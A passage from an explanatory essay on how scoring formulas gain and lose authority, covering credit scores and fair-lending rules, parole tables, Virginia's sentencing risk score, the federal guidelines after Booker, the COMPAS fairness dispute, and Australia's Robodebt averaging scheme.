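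The staff then checked whether any characteristic was standing in for race by recalculating the model using people of a single race. A characteristic that had been useful only as a substitute for race should lose its weight in such a sample. The scores barely changed. When they repeated the test for age, the scores of younger people and recent immigrants fell and those of older people rose. The staff traced this effect to the length of a person's credit history. Dropping that characteristic would have made the model less accurate, because it also predicted repayment among people of the same age.

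None of this compared scores with loan officers. Peter McCorkell, Fair, Isaac's general counsel, told the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that scoring improved on human judgement by 20 to 30%, in either fewer bad loans or more approvals. Calvin Bradford, a fair-lending consultant, objected that one comparison behind the firm's case used lenders who already wanted to replace their judgmental systems, which were probably worse than most. His objection weakens the figure, but the wider research on formulas and experts also favours formulas.

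### Objections and replies

Even a correct formula gives a wrong score if the credit record is wrong. Scoring's defenders point out that loan officers rely on the same records, but an officer may notice a mistake that a program would include in the score. McCorkell conceded that scoring had made matters worse in one respect, because a mortgage officer could once disregard a disputed debt, whereas a score stays the same until the bureau changes its record. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac told lenders to ignore scores based on bad data, but he acknowledged that many lenders did not make the effort to document such cases.

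Even accurate records can carry old disadvantages forward. Bradford illustrated this with a deliberately extreme example. Among 100,000 applicants, all 10,000 from minorities score below a cutoff of 620, and so do 20,000 of the 90,000 white applicants. The score is equally accurate for both groups below the cutoff, where 10% of each would default. The lender therefore refuses 9,000 minority applicants who would have repaid, which is 90% of all minority applicants. It also refuses 18,000 white applicants who would have repaid, but they are only 20% of all white applicants.

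McCorkell replied that income, property and employment are unequal in America, so an accurate measure of risk will be unequal too. He considered a score fair if it assessed risk consistently for everyone. Bradford wanted lenders to justify the number of good borrowers they turned away. More data cannot settle this disagreement, because both men could accept every figure in the example. The 2007 test for substitutes does not settle it either, because a characteristic can predict repayment equally well among white borrowers and still reflect how much wealth a family has been able to build.

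Critics also complained that companies kept their formulas secret. The Federal Reserve considered both credit scoring and loan officers' judgment opaque, since scoring companies publish only general information about their models and loan officers may not apply consistent rules even within one firm. Giving applicants the reasons for a refusal helps them only to a limited extent. Bradford described a man who had never missed a payment but had a low score, mainly because he had too many open credit lines. After he consolidated his debts, he continued to receive low scores because he had too few.

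Borrowers could not easily see their own scores until the early 2000s. Poon traces the change to mortgage brokers, who began blaming FICO scores when their customers could not get loans. California passed a law in 2000, and Fair Isaac, facing the threat of a similar federal rule, opened a website where people could pay to see their scores. In January 2003 the firm advertised the site during the Super Bowl.

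### Fair-lending rules in 2025 and 2026

For decades Regulation B also covered disparate impact, the legal idea that a practice can be unlawful if it falls more heavily on a protected group without sufficient business justification, even if the lender applies it to everyone alike. Regulators could ask whether another scorecard would predict nearly as well and refuse fewer minority applicants. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to move away from disparate-impact enforcement, and in November the CFPB proposed removing disparate impact from Regulation B.

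The bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. The bureau adopted the rule as proposed, and *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) took effect on July 21, 2026. The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying and restricts special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. Lenders still may not treat applicants differently because of their race or sex, and must still give reasons for a refusal.

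The courts have yet to settle the matter. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing and development group sued the CFPB on October 29, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), an announcement from the National Consumer Law Center, which represents them. Theirs is the second challenge, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. New Jersey has meanwhile adopted its own disparate-impact rule. Mortgage lenders are suing to block it, arguing that it would push them towards race-conscious decisions, according to *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026).

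### Why lenders never gave scoring up

Credit scoring makes many mistakes, but they are scattered. The 236 good borrowers refused in the invented example don't know one another, and each has a letter giving a plausible reason. There is no single event for newspapers to report, so nothing obvious would trigger the withdrawal of scoring's authority.

The lender decides whether to keep the scorecard and receives most of the benefit. In the example, a cutoff of 100 raises its profit from $29,400 to $127,000, while the applicants it wrongly refuses bear much of the harm. If one lender gave up scoring while its competitors kept it, it would also tend to attract the risky borrowers they had turned away.

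The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 lets borrowers dispute entries in their credit records, and a later amendment gives them a free copy of each bureau's report once a year. Borrowers can use these rights to fix mistakes in their own files, but the rights also turn objections to scoring into requests to correct a file, which leaves the formula's authority unchanged.

Lending based on human judgment had a poor reputation as well. A credit expert told Marketplace that borrowers once dealt with a banker who knew their family from church or the golf course and decided largely on gut feeling. Credit bureau files in the 1960s could include a person's drinking habits and sexual orientation. People whom bankers had denied credit because of their race or sex had little reason to want that system back.

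These conditions existed together for most of the period, so one case cannot show how much each mattered. The critics' proposals suggest that the lack of an attractive alternative mattered a lot. Bradford called scoring a significant efficiency and wanted mortgage scores based on mortgage data. The Federal Reserve suggested adding rent and other regular bills to credit records, which might give a fuller picture of recent immigrants. Both proposals would improve scoring rather than replace it.

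The latest dispute is about whose score lenders should use. William Pulte, head of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which regulates Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, has attacked FICO as a monopoly. In September 2026 he allowed every lender that sells loans to the two companies to use VantageScore 4.0, a competing score created by the three credit bureaus (Once, 2026, *FHFA opens VantageScore 4.0 to all GSE lenders immediately*). That month, 37% of applications in Fannie Mae's underwriting system included a VantageScore (Bolivar, 2026, *Pulte targets FICO ‘monopolies’ while lenders shift to VantageScore*). The agency also plans to finish introducing a newer FICO model, 10T, by September 2028.

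## Binding rules and advice in parole, bail and sentencing

Parole boards began using point scores about 25 years before consumer lenders did, but the scores have had much less authority over prisoners than over borrowers. A lender can refuse a loan on the score alone, while in American criminal justice the score almost always goes to a judge or board member who can ignore it. The main exception was a set of federal sentencing rules that bound judges for 17 years, until the Supreme Court made them advisory.

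### Burgess's parole table

Parole is the early release of a prisoner under supervision. In the mid-1920s Illinois had more than 7,000 prisoners, and a supervisor and three assistants decided which of them to parole. *From the Ne'er-Do-Well to the Criminal History Category* (Harcourt, 2003) reports that these officials gave each prisoner two or three minutes, and that the files were so jumbled that a researcher could need a day or more to read one. The state enlarged the parole board in 1927, and its chairman asked a group of academics to study how it worked.

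The sociologist Ernest Burgess scored parolees by counting the facts in their favour, a method that competed with the forecasts of prison psychiatrists. He took 1,000 parolees from each of three prisons and sorted them by 21 factors, such as type of offence, work record and number of accomplices. A man earned one point for each factor on which men in his category had broken parole less often than average. At Joliet prison, for example, 28.4% of all parolees broke parole, compared with 4.0% of those Burgess called recent immigrants and 70.5% of those he called hobos, so a recent immigrant would earn a point and a hobo would not.

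Schuessler (1955), in *Parole Prediction*, reprints the table that resulted.

| Points | Men | Broke parole |
|---|---|---|
| 16–21 | 68 | 1.5% |
| 14–15 | 140 | 2.2% |
| 13 | 91 | 8.8% |
| 12 | 106 | 15.1% |
| 11 | 110 | 22.7% |
| 10 | 88 | 34.1% |
| 7–9 | 287 | 43.9% |
| 5–6 | 85 | 67.1% |
| 2–4 | 25 | 76.0% |

Burgess studied 3,000 men, but the groups in the table add up to 1,000. Their combined violation rate is about 28%, the same as Joliet's, so the table probably covers only the Joliet prison.

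The top and bottom rows differ sharply, but most of the men were in the middle. Someone who predicted that all 1,000 would keep their parole would be wrong about 285 of them. Someone using the table would predict failure only for the 110 men with six points or fewer, because no other group was more likely to fail than succeed. That prediction would be right for 76 and wrong for 34, which reduces the total number of errors from 285 to 243, or by 15%. Schuessler reports that 22 published parole tables reduced errors by 16% on average. A board could still use such a table to decide whom to release first or supervise most closely, as Burgess suggested.

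The tables also went out of date. Illinois produced a new one in 1938, but at every score, men paroled in 1939 and 1940 broke parole less often than it predicted. The sociologist Lloyd Ohlin later worked out a way to adjust the table every year, using the results of men who had finished their first year on parole.

Illinois began using Burgess's method in 1932 and 1933, and a 1933 law paid for sociologists and actuaries to write a forecast for each prisoner who came before the parole board. By 1961 only one other state used statistical prediction in parole decisions. Schuessler blamed political, legal, economic and ideological circumstances for the slow spread, and conceded that the tables had not greatly reduced uncertainty. A parole board also lacks a lender's incentives, since it loses no money on a bad forecast and has no competitors. Statistical prediction became more popular in the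 1970s, when the federal parole authorities adopted a seven-factor score, and by 2004 about 28 states used a risk tool to guide parole.

Burgess's categories date from a time when many criminologists believed that people with inherited defects committed most crime. Stevenson and Cox (2026), in *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice*, argue that the early tools were a way to separate "normal" offenders, who could reform, from "born criminals", whom the state should confine indefinitely. They do not think this history discredits today's tools, but they ask whether calling someone "high risk" still treats danger as part of their character, when it may come from circumstances that somebody could change.

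Illinois abolished parole release in the late 1970s, when many states were moving from open-ended to fixed sentences. The parole table lost its authority because the board no longer had a release decision to make, which could happen without anyone finding fault with the formula.

### How Virginia's judges used a risk score

Mainly to save money, Virginia adopted a score for choosing which nonviolent offenders to keep out of jail and prison. The state had abolished parole in 1994 and lengthened sentences for violent offenders. To avert what *Assessing Risk* calls a fiscal "collapse" of the prison system, the legislature wanted to keep 25% of nonviolent offenders out, and it told a new sentencing commission to develop the score.

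Courts across the state began using it in July 2002 for people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences who had no violent record and for whom the state's sentencing guidelines recommended jail or prison. A probation officer or prosecutor added up the points on a worksheet. If the total fell below a cutoff, a ticked box on the cover page recommended an alternative punishment, such as probation instead of jail or a short jail term instead of prison. Judges had to give written reasons for departing from the guidelines, but both the usual sentence and the alternative counted as following them, so a judge could ignore the recommendation without explaining why.

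In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) first compared defendants just below the cutoff with those just above it. The two groups were very similar except for the ticked box, so any sudden change in sentences at the cutoff should be due to the recommendation. This method, called a regression discontinuity design, would fail if officials had adjusted the points to get the result they wanted, but the researchers found no jump at the cutoff in defendants' age, race or criminal record. Defendants just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

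The recommendation influenced judges, but they often rejected it. They gave an alternative punishment to only 44% of the defendants recommended for one.

A jump at the cutoff doesn't show whether the policy reduced incarceration overall, because judges may have become harsher towards everyone above it. To measure the overall effect, Stevenson and Doleac used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change among eligible defendants with the change among ineligible ones over the same years. Suppose incarceration fell from 80% to 76% among eligible defendants and from 80% to 77% among the rest. The score's estimated effect would be only one of those four percentage points, assuming both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend.

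The net effect on incarceration was close to zero. Sentences fell by about 7% for the fifth of defendants with the lowest predicted risk and rose by about 10% for the fifth with the highest. Judges seem to have treated a missing recommendation as a reason to sentence more harshly.

Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that this change reduced crime. It could have done so, even with the same number of people behind bars, by keeping the more dangerous ones there. In the 2019 version of the study, the share of defendants convicted of a new felony within three years rose by about one percentage point. The published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), reports no detectable gain in public safety and no detectable fall in incarceration. One check in its online appendix puts the rise in reoffending at 0.8 points, with plausible values from a fall of 0.2 to a rise of 1.8. A large benefit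 is therefore unlikely, although the evidence that the policy did harm is weak.

The way judges treated young people explains much of this. Being under 30 added 13 points to a defendant's score, while having been incarcerated five or more times as an adult added only 9. Young people reoffend more often, but judges have long been lenient with them because they seem less to blame. Defendants under 23 received sentences about 23% shorter than older defendants with the same score and recommended sentence. Young people's chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to that of older defendants, but it would have risen by 15 if judges had always followed the score.

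White defendants were 11 percentage points more likely to be classified as low risk than Black defendants with the same recommended sentence, largely because of differences in past incarceration and employment. Racial gaps in sentencing did not measurably change statewide, but they widened in the courts that responded most to the score. Judges gave Black defendants sentences about 12% longer than those of other defendants with the same score and recommended sentence.

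A second study of Virginia seems to contradict the finding on incarceration, though both results can be true. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes an analysis of more than 50,000 convictions, in which a recommendation made low-risk offenders 16% more likely to avoid incarceration for drug crimes, 11% for fraud and 6% for larceny. People who received a recommendation benefited, while people who did not were treated more harshly than before. Only a comparison with the period before 2002 captures both effects.

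The Tulane study also found that 14% of offenders reoffended when judges followed a recommendation for an alternative punishment, compared with about 26% when judges chose incarceration. This is weak evidence that following the score prevents crime, because judges may have rejected the advice when they saw warning signs the score left out, in which case the people they incarcerated were more likely to reoffend anyway.

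Virginia also introduced a separate score for sex offenders in 2001, which could only make the guidelines harsher. A high score raised the maximum recommended sentence by 50%, 100% or 300%. Yet among people convicted of rape, the chance of incarceration fell by five percentage points and sentences became about 24% shorter. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that low scores protected judges from political criticism. Several judges told them that releasing someone who reoffends harms a judge far more than locking up someone who would not have, and a low score gives the judge a second opinion to cite. This fits the theory that officials use formulas to protect themselves from blame, but the study did not test it directly.

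Judges appeared to use the nonviolent score less over time. *Judging Risk*, a separate study of Virginia, found that judges varied greatly in their use of the score and were divided in their opinions of it.

### Why simulations promised more

The Virginia results were disappointing partly because earlier research had predicted large gains. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) trained a program on New York City bail decisions, in which judges decide whether defendants wait for trial at home or in jail. They estimated that using the program could cut crime by nearly a quarter without jailing more people, or reduce the number of people jailed by about 42% without increasing crime. "Crime" mainly meant failing to return to court, the risk that judges were supposed to consider under New York law. Judges had released nearly half of the riskiest 1% of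 defendants.

Such an estimate is difficult because nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if judges had released them. Kleinberg and colleagues got around this by using differences in leniency among judges who see similar cases. Suppose one group of judges releases 90% of defendants and another releases 80%. The researchers can take the people the lenient group released and have the program choose the riskiest to jail until only 80% of that group's original defendants remain free. They know how everyone still free behaved, so they can compare the program's choices with those of the stricter judges.

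This method measures what would happen if the program made every decision. Virginia's judges followed the recommendation less than half the time, so even an excellent score could not have given the state the full benefit. The simulation also counts releasing a high-risk defendant as a mistake, even though a judge may know that a 19-year-old is high-risk and still think jail is wrong for someone that young. Stevenson and Doleac expect the same reluctance to affect bail decisions and conclude that earlier studies probably overestimated how often judges mispredict risk.

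The two studies also concern different decisions, places and outcomes, so the gap between them is not due to judges alone. Virginia's score was a weak predictor. Researchers often measure accuracy by how often a person who reoffended had a higher score than one who did not. Guessing would give 50%, and Virginia's score was right 57.9% of the time. A more sophisticated model that Stevenson and Doleac built reached only 59.1%, so better software would have added little. They point out that the score covered only nonviolent offenders, who are harder to tell apart than a more varied group. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) cite a review of six pretrial tools, which were right 64% to 73% of the time.

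Stevenson and Doleac simulated what would have happened if Virginia's judges had followed the score. If every low-risk defendant had avoided jail and prison, the incarceration rate would have fallen by about 19 percentage points. If those facing prison had received a year in jail instead, it would have fallen by about 7 points. A binding score could therefore have freed prison beds, as the legislature intended, but only by treating young defendants more harshly than judges were willing to.

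Evidence from other courts is broadly similar. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from their review that algorithmic advice has so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing, and that judges often override it. Researchers know little about when those overrides improve decisions. *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, by Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, found that bail scores in Texas did not increase violent reoffending before trial but may have slightly increased non-violent reoffending.

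The economist Alex Albright found that bail recommendations influenced judges partly by changing their incentives, as well as by giving them new information. Judges did not follow the recommendations equally for all defendants, and lenient recommendations widened the gap in bail outcomes between Black and white defendants with identical scores.

### The federal guidelines lose their binding force

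Congress tried much stronger control in the federal courts. In 1984 it created a commission to write sentencing guidelines, which took effect in November 1987. As with a paper scorecard, anyone can work out the result by hand, but the guidelines do not forecast what a defendant will do. According to Harcourt, the commission ran short of time after rejecting several drafts, so it based the guidelines mainly on the average sentences judges had given in the past, using detailed records of about 10,500 convictions.

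The guidelines have 43 offence levels and six categories of criminal history. Each combination gives a range in months, and the top of a range may exceed the bottom by no more than 25% or six months, whichever is greater.

Suppose a man robs a bank of $5,000 without a weapon or a death threat and quickly pleads guilty. Robbery starts at level 20. Robbing a bank adds two levels, and his early plea takes off three, which leaves him at level 19. He has two recent prior sentences, one of two years (three points) and one of 90 days (two points). Those five points put him in category III, where the range for level 19 is 37 to 46 months. With a clean record, his range would have been 30 to 37 months.

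Before 2005 the judge had to choose a sentence within that range unless the case had an unusual feature that the commission had not adequately considered. But the judge also decided many of the facts that went into the calculation. If the judge concluded that the robber had probably shown a gun, the offence level would rise by five, to 24, and the range would increase to between 63 and 78 months. This required neither a jury finding nor an admission by the man.

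The Supreme Court considered this problem in *United States v. Booker* (2005). A jury had convicted Freddie Booker of possessing at least 50 grams of crack cocaine with intent to sell it. The guidelines allowed a sentence of up to 21 years and 10 months on the facts the jury found. The judge then decided that Booker had probably possessed another 566 grams and had obstructed justice. These findings raised the minimum to 30 years, and the judge imposed that sentence.

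Five justices held that this violated the Sixth Amendment right to a jury trial. If a fact other than a previous conviction raises the maximum sentence the law allows, the defendant must admit it or a jury must find it beyond reasonable doubt. The Court could have kept the guidelines binding and required juries to find all the relevant facts, but a different majority of five decided that Congress would have preferred to keep the existing calculation and make it advisory. Justice Stephen Breyer, who had served on the commission that drafted the guidelines, wrote that part of the ruling.

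*Booker* clearly demoted the sentencing guidelines from binding rules to advice. The formula did not change, and judges could still use the same facts to calculate the range. The Court objected to making the result binding when a judge had found those facts without a jury, so the ruling did not depend on whether the guidelines produced good sentences.

Judges continued to use the guidelines after *Booker*. According to the commission's figures, about 72% of sentences were within the range shortly before the constitutional challenge, and about 62% were just after the ruling. The share continued to decline and was below half by fiscal year 2023. These figures overstate how often judges reject the formula, because prosecutors request many of the lower sentences, for example when a defendant has helped with another investigation.

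The guidelines also influence sentences outside the range. A federal judge must still calculate the range correctly before choosing a sentence, and must explain the choice. Appeal courts may presume that a sentence within the range is reasonable. In *Peugh v. United States* (2013), the Supreme Court cited evidence that sentences rise and fall with the range. It held that a court may not use a version of the guidelines adopted after the crime if the change creates a significant risk of a longer sentence. The Court normally applies that protection to laws, so it was treating the guidelines as more than advice.

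Virginia's experience suggests that judges follow advice more often when they have to account for rejecting it. The state's sentencing guidelines have always been voluntary, yet judges follow them in about 80% of cases, nearly twice the rate at which they accepted the risk score's recommendations. A judge who departs from the guidelines must write down a reason, and state legislators, who decide every eight years whether to reappoint each judge, have formally considered compliance since 2009. Neither applied when a judge rejected the risk score's recommendation. The comparison is rough because the guidelines allow a range of sentences, and a judge may often have chosen a sentence in that range anyway.

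### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS is a commercial risk score that courts use in bail, sentencing and probation decisions. In 2016 ProPublica compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their later arrest records. Among those not arrested again within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. Among those who were arrested again, it had rated 28% of Black defendants as low risk, compared with 48% of white defendants.

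Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that ProPublica was using the wrong test. A judge who sees a high score wants to know how likely the person is to reoffend, and that likelihood was similar for both races. About 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants with higher scores went on to reoffend.

Both sets of figures were correct, as an example with two groups of 1,000 people can show. In group A, 500 people will be rearrested, and in group B, 300 will. In each group, a score gives a high-risk label to 60% of the people who will be rearrested, and 60% of the people with that label are rearrested.

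| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| High risk and will reoffend | 300 | 180 |
| High risk but will not reoffend | 200 | 120 |
| Will not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| Share of non-reoffenders labelled high risk | 40% | 17% |

A high-risk label means the same thing in both groups, but a person in group A who will not reoffend is more than twice as likely to receive it. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that this follows from the arithmetic. Let *p* be the share of a group who reoffend, *v* the share of high-risk people who reoffend, and *t* the share of reoffenders whom the score labels high risk. Then

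share of non-reoffenders labelled high risk = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) ÷ v] × t.

If two groups reoffend at different rates, a risk score cannot equalise all three of these measures across them unless it makes no mistakes: the share of people labelled high risk who reoffend, the share of reoffenders labelled high risk, and the share of non-reoffenders labelled high risk. Kleinberg and two colleagues independently proved a similar result. Designers can equalise the third measure, but then a high-risk label will imply a different chance of reoffending in each group, or the score will miss a larger share of reoffenders in one of them.

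The proof does not settle which kind of equality matters most. ProPublica's measure reflects the perspective of a defendant who would not have reoffended, and Northpointe's that of a judge reading the score. Bradford and McCorkell had much the same disagreement about credit scores.

The proof also takes the recorded rates of reoffending as given. In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) argue that this is a mistake because the records track arrests rather than crimes committed. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same behaviour, a score that predicts arrests accurately will exaggerate how dangerous Black defendants are. They analysed ProPublica's data and found that common prediction models made its racial bias worse, and that making the models fairer need not make them less accurate about violent crime, which they consider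 the kind of accuracy that matters.

Their argument weakens the usual claim that fairness must reduce public safety. It doesn't establish how much of the difference in arrest rates is due to policing because, as they acknowledge, there are no reliable data on who commits crimes. It also doesn't change the arithmetic, since any two groups with different true rates would produce the same conflict.

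Critics also say that COMPAS is not especially accurate. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai put its accuracy at about 65%, roughly the same as people with no expertise in criminal justice. Stevenson and Doleac cite research in which a formula using only two facts about a defendant did as well as COMPAS, which can use 136. These results make a secret formula harder to justify, since a public one that a defendant could check by hand might be just as accurate.

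Eric Loomis contested this secrecy in *State v. Loomis* (2016). He had pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent, and the judge mentioned his high COMPAS scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge a score whose formula the company would not reveal, and that the score relied on his sex and on information about groups rather than on facts about him as an individual.

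The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It ruled that judges may consider a COMPAS score but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. Judges must also give other reasons for the sentence. Reports containing a score must warn them that the formula is secret, that it relies on group data, and that some studies have questioned its treatment of minorities. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

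*Loomis* formally restricted the score's authority, but the restriction is hard to enforce because a judge can be influenced by the score and then give other reasons that would have supported the same sentence. The warnings also don't specify how far a judge should discount the score. Stevenson and Doleac write that courts have placed little restriction on such tools.

### Reversals and continued use

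Some of the tools' supporters changed their minds, including the Pretrial Justice Institute, a group that campaigns for bail reform. It had promoted risk scores for years as a replacement for cash bail, under which a defendant who can't pay stays in jail. In February 2020 it announced that the tools could no longer be part of its solution, because they relied on data shaped by racial inequality. The tools lost an important supporter, but the institute had no power to remove them from courts.

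A 2018 California law would have abolished cash bail and used risk scores to sort people after arrest. Most people with low scores would have gone free within about a day without seeing a judge, so for them the score would have been close to binding. Bail companies, which would have lost their business, collected enough signatures to put the law to a referendum before it took effect. In November 2020, about 56% of voters rejected the law.

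It's hard to know what voters were rejecting, though the vote is often treated as a defeat for algorithms. Bail companies opposed the law to preserve cash bail, while Human Rights Watch wanted to end cash bail but opposed the law because of its risk tools. Other voters may have worried about crime. The result also kept a formula from gaining authority it did not yet have. Many California counties were already using risk scores to advise judges, and the vote did not require them to stop.

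Other states continued to approve such tools. A 2019 Idaho law opened the workings of pretrial risk scores to public inspection and barred companies from keeping them as trade secrets. An Idaho order approving risk assessment tools took effect in January 2025.

The use of risk scores at sentencing seems to have changed little. In 2019 Stevenson and Doleac counted 28 states that used them, and at least seven more where some counties did. The 2023 appendix to their study lists 27 states, and six more where some counties used them. The small difference may reflect how they counted, and does not suggest a general retreat. In *History of Risk Assessment*, the US Justice Department's Bureau of Justice Assistance calls using statistical scores to classify people "accepted practice", but adds that the scores do not replace professional judgement.

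Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that most of these tools use traditional statistics, which would still be familiar to Burgess. They could identify only one advanced machine-learning system in real use, at Pennsylvania's parole board. Criminal records contain fairly few useful facts about each person, so complex models have little extra information to use.

Researchers are now paying more attention to how judges use the scores. *Triage Score* (2026) uses a randomised trial in Utah to evaluate and improve the Public Safety Assessment, a nine-factor score for pretrial decisions. Its method can compare decisions made by judges alone, decisions made by judges who see the score, and decisions based on the score alone.

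## Automated welfare debts in Australia and Michigan

Welfare agencies in Australia and Michigan gave software more authority than a risk score has in an American court, where the judge can usually ignore it. The agencies used the software to compare what people had told them with other records. If the two didn't match, the agency issued a finding against the person, which stood unless the person disproved it.

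On the scale of authority, these systems are closest to "acts unless vetoed", except that the accused person, not an official with the file, had to stop a wrong result. That person might have moved house, thrown away old payslips or never seen the letter, but the agencies treated a lack of reply as proof. In both systems, a case began with a mismatch in one person's records, whereas Dutch welfare offices scored people on how likely they were to commit fraud.

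### How Robodebt calculated a debt

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services started in 2015 to recover overpaid benefits. Australians on income support reported their earnings every fortnight, and the benefit for that fortnight fell as earnings rose. The tax office instead recorded the total each employer had paid a person over the year.

The department had compared the two records for years, but its staff used to investigate a mismatch before claiming any money. They read the file and could order an employer to supply payroll details. According to the official inquiry, as excerpted in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, staff had reviewed about 20,000 mismatches for each tax year. The new scheme covered 866,857 mismatches from three tax years, and the department hoped to handle most of them online without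 staff.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people connected with the scheme, describes the calculation.

1. The department took a person's income for the year from the tax office's records.
2. It divided that income equally among the fortnights.
3. It compared the average with the earnings the person had reported for each fortnight.
4. If the average was higher, it invited the person to show that the original report was right.
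5. If the person didn't manage to, it demanded part of the benefit back.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the next 13 fortnights on benefit, correctly reporting zero earnings each time. Her employer's tax return shows A$26,000 for the whole year, so averaging attributes A$1,000 to every fortnight. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above A$100.

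| | What happened | After averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings in each of the first 13 fortnights | A$2,000 | A$1,000 |
| Earnings in each of the last 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due in each of the last 13 fortnights | A$500 | A$50 |
| Benefit paid in each of the last 13 fortnights | A$500 | A$500 |
| Total overpayment | A$0 | A$5,850 |

The department could add a 10% penalty, which would bring her bill to A$6,435. She owes nothing.

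A man who earned A$1,000 in all 26 fortnights, and reported zero for the 13 in which he also claimed benefit, would have the same tax record and would really owe A$5,850. The two cases are indistinguishable from an annual total. Averaging gives the right answer for someone with steady earnings, but Professor Peter Whiteford analysed government data and found that almost nobody who had income while on these payments had completely stable earnings, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*.

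To disprove the debt, the woman would need payslips that might be five years old, which nobody had told her to keep. The department still had the power to get the same information from her employer. If she did not pay, it could deduct money from her current benefit, take her tax refund or send debt collectors.

### Savings and early warnings

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, examined how the scheme began and why it lasted. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) gives its main findings. Officials proposed the scheme in 2014, when ministers were pressing them hard for savings. The first version was expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years, according to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) on the legal blog barnoldlaw. The government budgeted for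 total savings of A$4.77 billion from 2014–15 to 2021–22.

These projections assumed that a mismatch usually meant a debt. But many mismatches had innocent explanations, and the commission thought staff had probably already found most of the real overpayments for those years.

Officials had several warnings before the scheme reached full scale. In 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare law, advised that averaged debts might not be consistent with the legislation, which based benefits on fortnightly income. Human Services ran its own check the same year and found that just over 95% of the debts it calculated by averaging differed from the amounts its staff calculated by hand, though that figure doesn't show how large the differences were.

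In February 2015 officials told the social services minister, Scott Morrison, that the plan would need a change in the law. The proposal that went to a cabinet committee a month later did not mention averaging and assured ministers that the department would not change how it calculated overpayments.

Human Services then tried the process on 2,600 people, and about 60% did not respond, far more than the budget had assumed. The department planned to use averaging whenever someone did not reply, so at the same rate, 866,857 mismatches would produce about 520,000 averaged calculations. Staff drafted a briefing on the results for the head of the department, but a manager decided not to send it.

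The online system started in July 2016, and by the new year the press was reporting many complaints. The minister for human services, Alan Tudge, made some fixes, including a manual step that staff had to complete before the system calculated a debt by averaging. This did little good while staff had to apply the same arithmetic. The department also suspended averaging for some people between February and August 2017, but then resumed it and used it in roughly 52% to 66% of debts over the next three financial years.

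The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, might have ended the scheme in 2017. He asked for the legal advice on averaging, but Social Services first sent only a new opinion that defended averaging as a last resort. When it later handed over the 2014 advice, it falsely claimed that Human Services had since changed the scheme to deal with the problem. The Ombudsman relied on Social Services' assurances, and both departments cited his report in their defence.

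### Why tribunal losses did not stop the scheme

People could also challenge their debts at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and many won. On March 8, 2017, Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that averaged tax data could not prove a debt. He told the department to recalculate the debt from fortnightly pay records. The department's lawyers found no grounds to appeal, and the department did not. Elizabeth Bundy, the official in charge of appeals, later admitted she had never read the ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

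An appeal would have taken the case to the tribunal's second tier, where the ruling would have become public. First-tier rulings were not published, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, so the department could lose there without other claimants finding out. Bill Shorten, a minister in the government that set up the inquiry, told parliament that the tribunal had rejected averaging in 424 cases (Department of Social Services, *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*). Shorten was attacking his political opponents, but he took the number from the commission's findings.

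The department could easily afford these losses. If each of the 424 debts had been A$5,000, giving them up would have cost A$2.1 million, while the scheme was supposed to save billions. Each ruling cancelled one person's debt but left the method in place for everyone else. Carney (2023), in *The Automated Welfare State*, estimates that tribunal members corrected only one in 2,000 robodebts.

The department argued that it could reject Carney's reasoning because not all other tribunal members had adopted it. This argument has some force, since one member's ruling did not bind the others. But the department had not told the other members about the rulings that it had lost and chosen not to appeal, which made disagreement among them more likely.

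### The concession and the settlements

In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz sent the Department of Social Services a draft opinion on whether averaging was lawful. The department paid the bill but never had the opinion finalised. In February 2019 Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court, whose ruling could settle the law for everyone. The department recalculated her debt within days and tried to avoid a ruling on averaging.

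Government lawyers advised in March 2019 that Masterton had good prospects of winning. The department then took five months to ask the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, for an opinion. His opinion, which arrived on September 24, was that averaging was unlawful. The minister responsible did not learn of it until October 29.

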